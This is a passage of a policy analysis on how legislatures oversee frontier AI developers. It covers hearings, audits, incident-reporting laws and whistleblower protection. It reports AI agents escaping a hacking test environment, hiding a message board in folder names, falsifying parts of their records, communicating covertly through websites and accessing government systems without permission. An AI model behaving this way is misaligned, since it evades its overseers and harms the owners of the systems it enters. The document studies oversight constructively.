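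On 22 September the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sent ten questions to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The questions covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs also planned to ask whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deception by models and evidence that humans had lost control. Byrne wanted written answers before the hearing and gave the companies until 29 September to confirm they would attend.

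These topics mostly concern the rules a company would accept. A policy director can say whether his company supports compulsory reporting without consulting its records, so even full answers to Byrne might have contained little confidential safety information. Casar, by contrast, had asked OpenAI for counts, dates and names, which the company could find only in its files.

Byrne invited the four companies by letter, and all of them came. Google and OpenAI had declined to attend the joint Commons session on copyright early in 2025, but staying away would have looked much worse after the summer's breaches. On 13 October MPs heard from the companies, four former employees turned whistleblowers, and senior officials.

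Witnesses at the session disagreed over binding rules, Infobae reported. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some, while Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta would not endorse them. Eight days earlier, the New York City Council had asked the same four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026) reported the witnesses' remarks on testing and risk.

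| Company | Binding safety rules (London) | Tests and release decisions (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In favour; voluntary commitments are not enough | Independent evaluation is among the most important parts of the process |
| OpenAI | In favour of some, starting with incident reports | It will not release models that it does not consider safe |
| Google DeepMind (Google in New York) | No endorsement; its priority is standards | It uses frameworks to detect dangerous abilities |
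| Meta | No endorsement; Britain already has regulators for each sector | It has a safety system with several layers |

None of the reported remarks amounts to the promise the council requested. OpenAI's answer comes closest and might be mistaken for a yes if read alone, but it leaves the decision with OpenAI, which could still consider a model safe after it had failed an outsider's test.

The most specific safety information reported from London concerned a model that OpenAI had decided not to release. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He offered this as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously, and it may well be. To judge that, MPs would need the test results, the standard the model missed, and the scores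 of earlier models that OpenAI did release. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. MPs could gauge the scale of the work from that figure, but not how many of the flaws were serious.

MPs also asked what would happen if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith replied that Anthropic would take it off the market if the evidence was convincing. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could stop training or deployment if it controlled the model, but TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both men added a qualification. Other firms can host a developer's models on their own computers, where the developer may be unable to switch them off. A minister planning for an emergency would need to know which models this applies to and who hosts them.

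Much of the other testimony repeated what was already public. De Zoete told MPs that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one that the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little of the Cabinet Office, which had taken over responsibility for AISI, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had made much the same points in September. OpenAI had also backed binding rules a month earlier, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. Still, a minister will now find it harder to imply that AISI approves models before release, because AISI's director has publicly denied it.

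The session seems to have produced the least new information on incidents. By 10 September Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, and CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported signs that the full extent of the hacks was not yet known. The main press accounts of the London session contain no total from Duff Gordon, whereas Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

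The hearing may also have prompted the government to move faster. Shortly before it, Narayan promised to consider stronger legal protections and to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

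### The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*

In November the committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each applied its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether a model met it.

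The former employees could describe a company's culture without revealing a protected document, and it helped MPs to hear them on the same day as the companies. But their evidence about contracts suggests that others with relevant knowledge may have stayed away. Former employees may risk more by testifying than company witnesses do, because they could be sued or lose valuable shares.

The report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Five concern information:

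- No public body has a statutory power to access models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers need not complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before they deploy a high-risk system.
- They need not report incidents or near misses.
- Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The other five are undefined thresholds for unacceptable harm, weak controls on training and internal use, no power to halt unsafe work, poor safeguards for models that nobody can recall once released, and inadequate liability and redress.

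The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to fill most of these gaps. The regulator could demand independent verification, pause risky training, block releases and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. AISI would not have to enforce rules against companies whose cooperation it needs, although it might still struggle to get that cooperation if developers expected its findings to reach the regulator.

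The committee asked for much less for itself. It argued that Parliament, companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. But the recommendations, as SCL describes them, would give independent evaluators access and a regulator powers, and include no route for the evidence to reach a committee. If Parliament enacted them unchanged, Byrne's successors might still have to write to AISI and wait for a date.

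### Publication by default: the case of pesticide studies

A hearing depends on someone asking the right question. European pesticide law avoids this problem by routinely making companies' safety studies public, a change made because the earlier, more secretive system lost public trust.

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the EU must pay for laboratory studies of it and submit them to regulators. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the evidence. For years the public could read EFSA's assessment but not most of the studies behind it. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had asked somewhat different questions and reviewed different evidence. The cancer agency relied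 on published research, while EFSA also used unpublished company studies that outsiders could not check.

Two requests for the studies reached the EU's General Court. Anthony Tweedale, a chemicals policy researcher, wanted two toxicity studies that officials had used to set the safe daily intake of glyphosate. Four Green members of the European Parliament, led by Heidi Hautala, wanted the unpublished cancer studies. As in the later dispute over vaccine contracts, the members applied under rules open to any citizen. EFSA gave them data and findings but withheld the sections on methods and the laboratories' discussion of the results. It argued that the members could check its work without those sections and that releasing them would harm the companies. Without the methods, a reader cannot tell whether the laboratory used enough animals or dosed them for long enough.

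On 7 March 2019 the court annulled both refusals. Under EU law, the public interest in information about emissions into the environment automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests. The court rejected EFSA's argument that laboratory studies were not about emissions, because people normally spray weedkiller on fields and the public is entitled to know what it does there.

The EU had already begun to change the law, partly because more than a million people had signed a petition against glyphosate and the secrecy of the studies. Regulation 2019/1381, which took effect in March 2021, requires EFSA to publish the studies that support an application. To keep a passage secret, a company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. The passage must also fall within a short list of categories, such as manufacturing processes and business strategy. The company submits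 both a full and a redacted version, and public officials decide whether to accept the redactions.

The same law created a register of studies to stop companies from hiding bad results. When a company commissions a study, it must notify EFSA of the title, scope and dates, and laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA of the study separately. If the company leaves a registered study out of its application, it must explain why, and an unexplained omission can block or delay the assessment.

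Research on pesticides shows why a register is necessary. In 2023, the toxicologists Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University reported on 35 studies of pesticides' effects on developing brains, all of which companies had given to the American regulator. They found that companies had not disclosed nine of these studies to the EU authorities. A rule requiring the EU authorities to publish every study they held would have missed all nine. The studies predate the register, so the finding doesn't show whether it has worked.

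Publication has also let outsiders challenge studies that regulators accepted. In 2021 two scientists at the Medical University of Vienna analysed 53 company studies of whether glyphosate damages genes and judged only two reliable by current standards. A campaign group had paid for the analysis, and many of the studies were old, so some would naturally fall short of newer test guidelines. After another review, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in November 2023. Publication allowed critics to argue about particular experiments and regulators to answer them, but it did not settle the dispute.

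Part of this system would suit AI. The law could list the few grounds on which a developer may redact a safety evaluation and require an official to check each redaction. California instead lets the developer decide first what to redact. A public register of tests would be even more valuable. Suppose Larkfield runs six biological-weapons tests on a model and describes only the two with reassuring results in its system card. A committee that reads the card has no reason to ask about the other four. If Larkfield had to register each test before running it, anyone could see that the card left out four tests.

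A pesticide maker needs safety studies to get its product approved, so it cannot avoid embarrassing results by skipping a test. An AI developer that had to publish every evaluation, but had no duty to carry any out, could run fewer. Mandatory publication therefore needs mandatory testing alongside it, or even the developer may know less about its systems.

### Objections to public scrutiny

Critics of hearings complain that witnesses recite rehearsed answers. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked Rob Sherman of Meta and Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, whether their companies could recall a model found to be unsafe. PC Gamer reported that Sherman talked at length about what other firms should do when they deploy a model, and that Larter did not answer, although time was short. In February 2026 Sherman told the human rights committee that Britain's approach to AI was "really thoughtful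 and sensible", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. He praised it again in October.

A rehearsed answer can still be useful. Duff Gordon had surely prepared his answer about withdrawing a model, but it was more useful than what the Lords heard in 2023 because he stated the condition on which it depended. Committees can make rehearsal less helpful to witnesses by asking for facts instead of attitudes. A witness can prepare a polite way to avoid saying how many sandbox escapes occurred last year, but viewers will notice that the number is missing.

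Legal caution is harder to overcome. California had subpoenaed OpenAI two weeks before the London hearing, and the Federal Trade Commission sent its subpoenas the day after. Parliamentary privilege does not bind a court in California, so a sensible lawyer would have advised Duff Gordon to say nothing about the incidents beyond what OpenAI had already published. A private session might help a little, but he would still have to worry about leaks and later demands for the transcript. A legal duty to publish avoids much of the difficulty because the company no longer has to decide whether to volunteer a damaging fact.

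Some details of AI safety tests are too dangerous to publish, and the comparison with pesticides is least helpful for these. The transcript of a successful cyberattack test may contain the attack itself, whereas a study of tumours in rats would be little help to someone planning a poisoning. A public register would therefore have to leave out transcripts, but could still list each test's date and the ability it measured.

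Legislators also perform for the cameras at televised hearings. Infobae reported that Byrne told Wired the October session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He may have been right, but a chair who sets out to prove a point is less likely to pursue an answer that complicates it. The companies' disagreement over binding rules made a good headline. The qualification about models hosted by other firms mattered more in an emergency, but it called for duller questions about contracts and server access. A committee could have its staff or an outside expert ask those questions in writing, publish the replies, and use the televised session to ask about whatever the companies had left out.

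## Routine inspection and response to alarms

A committee can ask a developer precise questions only if it already has some idea of what went wrong. It can get that idea through routine inspection or by waiting for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms", and argues that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms.

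### Why legislators wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress did oversee government agencies, even though its members seldom went looking for misconduct. They said Congress had enabled citizens and interest groups to follow an agency's decisions, challenge them and complain to their representatives. They were responding to critics who saw the lack of inspections as neglect of Congress's duty.

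Routine inspection takes up a legislator's time, and most of what she inspects turns out to be fine. She can check only a small sample, so she also misses decisions that hurt her voters. If she waits for complaints, the people who complain do much of the work of finding the problem, and their cases show her what a vaguely worded law means in practice. She can also claim credit for helping them. McCubbins adds in *Abdication or Delegation?* that a problem found through routine inspection might not concern any constituent, in which case finding it would win her no votes.

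These reasons mostly explain why alarms suit legislators, but the public may need something else. McCubbins observes that members of Congress face no political consequences when large, scattered groups fail to take part in an agency's decisions, because such groups rarely have much influence on elections. The people who would suffer from a future AI disaster are such a group.

Responding to an alarm can still help prevent a recurrence. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agencies' infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress held a hearing on them. Committees choose which infractions to examine, so their choice of cases may explain part of the difference. Congress also sets agencies' budgets, which gives it leverage over them that it lacks over an AI company.

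The theory assumes that people harmed by a decision will notice and complain. Hall and Miler (2008) describe this as a belief that aggrieved interests "will invariably sound" the alarm, and add that researchers know far less about when legislators then step in. For federal agencies, the assumption is fairly plausible because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce that it is considering a new policy, invite comments and explain its decision. McCubbins notes that interested groups can call on Congress at any point in this process.

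An AI developer can train a model and use it internally without announcing it. When OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in May 2026, they had not yet hurt any outsider, and no outsider could have known about the notes. Under the alarm theory, legislators would learn of such a case only if an employee spoke up.

Alarms may also work badly at the state level, where much of America's AI safety law is made. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that fewer watchdog groups and reporters follow them. An emergency office in Sacramento that mishandled a developer's incident report would face less outside scrutiny than a federal department would.

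### When a legislator can believe a warning

A person who raises an alarm may be mistaken or lying. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, asked when a legislator can learn from someone else's report. She could inspect an agency herself, but that is expensive. She could ask the agency, but it may not want to tell her. She could also ask an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead her.

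They modelled the problem as a game. Suppose an agency proposes to let Larkfield release a new model, and a legislator must either accept the proposal or keep the present rules, which forbid the release. She wants whichever policy lies closer to her own preferences, but she doesn't know the consequences of the proposal. The game then proceeds in steps:

1. An informed party, such as Larkfield, tells her that the proposal is better or worse for her than the present rules. It may lie.
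2. With probability *v*, a separate source reveals the truth. If Larkfield lied, it then pays a penalty, *t*.
3. The legislator decides whether to pay for an inspection of her own.
4. She accepts or rejects the proposal.

The expected cost of a lie is *t* × *v*. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of exposure is one in ten, a lie costs Larkfield $100,000 on average. Larkfield will not lie to gain less than that, so the legislator can rule out small lies, but not one that would save a launch worth $50 million. Modest penalties therefore stop the least important lies first, which is discouraging if fines are meant to reveal catastrophic risks.

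Lupia and McCubbins find that a legislator learns more from a speaker when the penalty for lying is higher, when verification is more likely, when the speaker probably shares her preferences, and when the speaker has visibly accepted a loss or risk to act. With a few extreme exceptions, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but if all four are missing she learns nothing. An engineer who risks her job to report rushed testing meets the fourth condition, while a company that only assures a committee its models are safe does not.

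Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that shared preferences will often help. The people who report on a regulator's decisions are usually those who gain or lose from them, and they tend to hold stronger views than legislators, who have to please many kinds of voters. This seems true of AI, where a committee may not fully agree with either a developer that wants to release a model or a campaign group that wants to stop all such work, and knows this when it reads their letters.

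Lupia and McCubbins suggest having opponents check one another, since a person with a reputation to protect will hesitate to lie in front of a rival. Developers would be well suited to this because they understand one another's technology, but they may be reluctant to expose a competitor's sandbox escapes because doing so invites questions about their own.

Biased informants also distort which problems a committee hears about. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare them to students who complain when a teaching assistant marks them too harshly but never when the marks are too generous. Customers will likewise complain when a chatbot refuses harmless requests, but those who enjoy its weak safeguards probably won't report them. Cameron and Gordon also describe people who raise the alarm over minor matters so often that nobody listens. They write mainly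 about elections and conclude that a challenger's accusation is useful only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake, as a developer could dismiss an anonymous warning without dates or documents.

### Why several overseers may inspect less

By September 2026, members of both houses of Congress, several state attorneys general and a committee chair in London were asking about the Hugging Face breach. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows why more overseers may not produce more oversight, even when they all want the same thing.

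In his model, two legislative bodies oversee one agency. Either can pay for an audit that may reveal what the agency is hiding, and both learn the result, so each has a reason to let the other pay. Suppose the truth about Larkfield is worth 10 points to each of two committees, and an audit costs 7 points and has a 60% chance of finding it. A committee that orders the audit gains 6 points on average and spends 7, so neither orders one, even though a single audit would bring the two committees an average of 12 points in total.

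Better inspection techniques can make the committees less likely to find the truth. Suppose an inspection costs 2 points and succeeds 70% of the time. If one committee inspects, the other can still raise its own expected gain by 2.1 points, before costs, with a second inspection. Both therefore inspect, and their combined chance of success is 91%. Now suppose a better technique raises each inspection's success rate to 75%. A second inspection would add only 1.9 points, which is less than it costs, so only one committee inspects. The chance of finding the truth falls from 91% to 75%, and the committees' combined gain, after costs, falls from 14.2 points to 13.

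These numbers simplify Gailmard's model, which also covers the rewards that overseers offer the agency. He also allows for benefits that only the inspecting committee enjoys, such as publicity, which may explain why so many legislators wrote to OpenAI at once. A published letter takes little effort and gets its author into the news, while reading thousands of pages of logs takes a lot of work, earns little attention, and helps every other committee as much as the one that does it. Under the model, we would therefore expect many letters and few people reading logs.

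### Larkfield's hundred failures

Suppose Larkfield has 100 safety failures a year. Fifteen harm somebody outside the company, and the victims report two-thirds of those, so alarms reveal 10. A patrol covers 20% of the company's activity and detects 70% of the failures it comes across, so it reveals 14. If the two methods work independently, the patrol will find, on average, 1.4 of the 10 failures that victims reported, so together the methods reveal about 23 (10 + 14 − 1.4).

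| Kind of failure | Number | Alarms reveal | A patrol reveals | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms an outsider | 15 | 10 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| Harms no outsider (silent) | 85 | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 14 | 22.6 |

The total depends on inspectors choosing cases independently of complaints. If they go where people have already complained, the patrol's 14 discoveries could include all 10 failures that the committee knew about, and the two methods would reveal only 14. If inspectors deliberately avoid those cases, the total could reach 24.

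Doubling the patrol's coverage would raise its discoveries to 28. Alarms would reveal only 15 failures even if every victim complained, because nobody outside Larkfield has felt the other 85. But employees can report those too. If they reported one in five, alarms would reveal 17 more failures, for a total of 27 instead of 10. A committee that relies on alarms could therefore gain more from protecting Larkfield's engineers than from a perfect complaints service for the public.

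The example so far assumes that all failures are equally harmful. Suppose instead that one of the silent failures is a hidden flaw that a model passes on to every successor it helps to train, and that this flaw causes 1,000 points of harm while each of the other 99 failures causes 1. Alarms from victims now reveal 10 points out of 1,099, or less than 1% of the harm. The patrol reveals 14%, or about 154 points, on average. This makes the patrol about 15 times better than the alarms when measured by harm, whereas it was somewhat better when measured by the number of failures.

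The patrol can do much worse than that average. In any one year, it has an 86% chance of missing the flaw. If the flaw persists and the inspectors choose a fresh sample every year, their cumulative chance of finding it doesn't exceed 50% until the fifth year, and by then Larkfield would have trained several successors.

Inspectors can improve their odds by sampling some work more heavily than the rest. If they examined 80% of the work that Larkfield's most capable models do inside the company, and recognised problems as well as before, they would have a 56% chance of finding the flaw there in the first year. They would have less time for the rest of Larkfield's business and would miss more minor failures, but that is worthwhile when one failure matters more than all the others. Somebody would have to guess correctly where the worst failure is likely to be.

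All these figures are invented, and no legislature knows the real ones. A legislature can't estimate them without routine inspections, because the number of complaints doesn't show how many failures went unnoticed.

### Tests and audits as patrols

Testing models before release is a form of routine inspection, because AISI does not wait for someone to be harmed. But which models it tests depends on what developers offer, and the tests examine the model's behaviour, not the company's. AISI could find that Larkfield's chatbot gives dangerous advice without learning that an engineer had warned of it in March.

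Developers also use automated monitors to watch their own systems. In October OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin. Catching an attack in a replay is easier because the monitors' designers already know what happened. Software alone is also not enough to recognise a failure. An older tool had raised an alert in June, but staff decided that the run could continue.

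Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring developers to undergo annual outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says gives developers time to prepare. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable audit requirement.

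The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, would require developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor with experience in AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

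The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents that the developer redacted before publication. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

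In Illinois, the developer pays the auditor, and developers also share the cost of administering the law. Routine inspection therefore costs legislators hardly more than responding to alarms. This weakens the reason McCubbins and Schwartz gave for legislators' dislike of routine inspection, which is that it is expensive.

The audit checks whether a developer obeys the law's rules on safety frameworks and publication, including whether it follows its own framework. However, it does not check whether the models are safe, which is a serious limit. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises two weeks of biological-weapons testing and the company does three days. The auditor should catch that, and might well find the memo about rushed testing while doing so, but if the framework had promised only three days, Larkfield would pass with the same testing.

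The developer also chooses its auditor and will probably want to hire the same firm again next year. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee does not depend on its findings. The emergency agency would have difficulty noticing this leniency because the bill entitles it to see only a version of the report that the developer has already redacted.

Audits may do more good by making incident reports honest, since an auditor who reads Larkfield's logs can discover that it hid an incident. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, this raises *v*. If the auditor would find 14% of hidden incidents and the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois, then the expected fine for hiding one is $140,000. For later violations, the maximum is $3 million and the expected fine is $420,000. Either sum is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.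 Damage to its reputation could be a bigger deterrent if the redacted report lets the public see what happened.

### What incident laws send to legislators

Laws that make developers report incidents serve as alarms, and what a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Illinois bill copies them. Two cover death or injury that results when someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or when the developer loses control of the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

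Victims, doctors and reporters would probably notice most of these incidents without a law. Only the remaining kind covers failures that outsiders might not notice. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED concluded that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped, but the wording leaves some room for doubt. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive their developer, yet agents hid a message board in folder names and falsified parts of their records. A lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't cover these acts. A clearer law would require developers to report any escape from a test environment, whatever the test was for.

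Legislators learn about incidents late and in little detail, as a comparison of the Californian law with the Illinois bill shows.

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Time a developer has to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What officials must send the legislature | Yearly anonymised totals for incidents and, separately, for employees' reports, from January 2027 | A yearly report with anonymised totals for incidents and advice on changing the law, from January 2029 |
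| What officials may also send it | Individual incident reports and employees' reports | Individual incident reports |
| What neither provision covers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use; employees' reports; unredacted audits |

Both states require officials to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The totals also don't show which developer was responsible. If Larkfield has four incidents in a year and its competitors have none, a Californian legislator who sees only the total may conclude that the industry has a problem. If Larkfield reports an incident on 2 January 2027, the next yearly total may not reach the Legislature for another 12 months.

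Some incidents may never appear in the Legislature's yearly totals. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own, even if the federal rule does not require developers to tell California anything. A company following that rule would report to the federal government instead, and the yearly total would fall even though the number of incidents had not. Illinois's bill has a similar provision, but it accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

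New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will publish annual reports that legislators can read, but developers do not send incident reports to legislators directly.

A yearly total of incidents is still useful, since a sudden rise would give a committee reason to ask questions. It would be much more useful if it were broken down by incident type and developer. California's law forbids naming the companies, although a company's name is rarely a trade secret and would seldom help an attacker.

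### The breach of Australian government websites

In October 2026, an Australian inquiry tested the assumption that victims notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. In June, one agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The data were not public, but the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported that they were not sensitive.

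Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach in September from an email that OpenAI sent to a generic inbox. When the federal parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, he agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age reported. Kwon described the intrusion as not very sophisticated, which makes it more worrying that the agency had apparently missed it.

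This was the kind of failure, described in the Larkfield example, that harms an outsider who does not report it. The agency hadn't seen the intrusion, so it could not have complained about it or complied with a law that required only the victims of AI incidents to report them. The law has to require developers to report too, since the developer may be the only party that knows.

The alarm therefore came late, from the company that had caused the harm. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of telling ministers. Both explanations are believable, but neither required a delay of months. OpenAI could have sent the agency a two-sentence notice and provided details later. Kwon accepted that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner,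 and said that it would now notify them even when it had only some of the facts.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has changed. KBC reported that the company had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited new alarms that go off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. One such case, the week before an executive was due to face a parliamentary committee, is encouraging but not enough to show that quick notification has become a habit.

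OpenAI's admission is fairly credible by the standards of Lupia and McCubbins because it harmed the company. OpenAI apologised in public, and the government began to consider whether the hack had broken Australian law. The companies' assurances that there was nothing more to find are harder to assess. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. These statements may be true, but making them did the companies no harm, and the committee had no independent way to check them.

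The reviews behind those statements were large routine inspections. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour. Its later warnings to outsiders are likely to start with what such searches find. A committee that waits for alarms may therefore depend on how carefully the company inspects itself and whether it chooses to report what it finds. Australian legislators could ask how the search works, what share of the records it has covered, and how many known incidents it missed when OpenAI tested it. The answers would help them judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

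Both companies told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. The experience with Medicare suggests that the reporting deadline in such a law should run from when a developer first has reason to suspect a breach. If it runs only from when the company understands what happened, a company can legally delay its report by investigating slowly.

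### Employee warnings and the three dismissed researchers

Employees are the most likely to reveal a failure that would otherwise stay hidden, and they have the most to lose by reporting it. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

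Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who raised a concern a monthly update. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concern and its response with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. If OpenAI's staff had used such a channel to report the message board in May, the company's leaders might have known about it before the July outage.

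SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across the message board would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate, and legislators are not on that list. The older law protects testimony to a public body holding a hearing, but only if the employee reasonably believes she is revealing a violation of the law. Rushed testing may be dangerous without being illegal, so the engineer who wrote Larkfield's memo would take a risk by handing it to a committee.

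OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. House Democrats named them in a letter on 29 October as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the safety group that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

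OpenAI has said it dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared its confidential information outside the company. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

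OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders. A leaked working exploit could do harm even if the leaker meant well, and a company that let each employee decide what to share could not keep any promise of confidentiality. Disappearing messages would make it hard for the company to find out what staff had disclosed. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, so turning them on does not prove that anyone sent a secret.

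The two accounts conflict on whether confidential information left the company, and the best evidence may no longer exist because the messages were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt could say what he received, though OpenAI would have reason to doubt a friendly witness. The company could show a committee the rule it applied and its record of the decision. Its explanation would look weak if it had let other employees talk to outside researchers in the same way, and much stronger if it had dismissed people for similar conduct unrelated to safety.

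SB 53 might not have helped the researchers under either account. The law protects disclosures only to listed recipients, and Greenblatt was not on the list, so it would not have covered them for telling him about a danger. If they told him nothing confidential, they made no protected disclosure to him, and the law would matter only if they had also reported a danger to someone on the list. Legislators could add independent safety researchers to the list, perhaps only those in groups that meet security standards. Developers would reasonably object to a rule that let staff send weapon-related test results to anyone claiming to be a safety researcher.

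The dismissals could reduce the number of warnings even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because other employees will act on what they believe happened. Lupia and McCubbins describe a similar trade-off, in which people act less often when they have more to lose by acting, but their actions are more informative. After October, a committee has more reason to take a warning from an OpenAI engineer seriously, but it will probably hear from fewer engineers. If staff at Larkfield had been reporting one in five silent failures and now reported one in twenty, their warnings would fall from 17 a year to about four. If one of the missing warnings concerned the hidden flaw, the added credibility of the remaining warnings would not make up for its loss.

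Former employees gave British MPs similar reasons for staying silent, including restrictive contracts and financial penalties. SB 53 directs courts to consider the chilling effect on other staff when an employee asks for a temporary order against retaliation. But a court can act only after somebody has sued, and many employees will stay silent because of the cost of a lawsuit.

A committee can lower the risk for an employee by asking her to describe a document instead of handing it over. The engineer at Larkfield could tell the committee's staff that she sent a memo about testing, when she sent it and who replied. The committee could then ask Larkfield for the memo by date. Larkfield would find it difficult to leave the memo out of its answer, and the engineer would not have disclosed any confidential text. Her employer might still work out who had talked, especially if only three people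 had seen the memo, so the committee should request a wider set of documents that includes it. House Democrats had no such description of a specific document when they wrote to OpenAI in August.

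## Whether a committee can judge the material it receives

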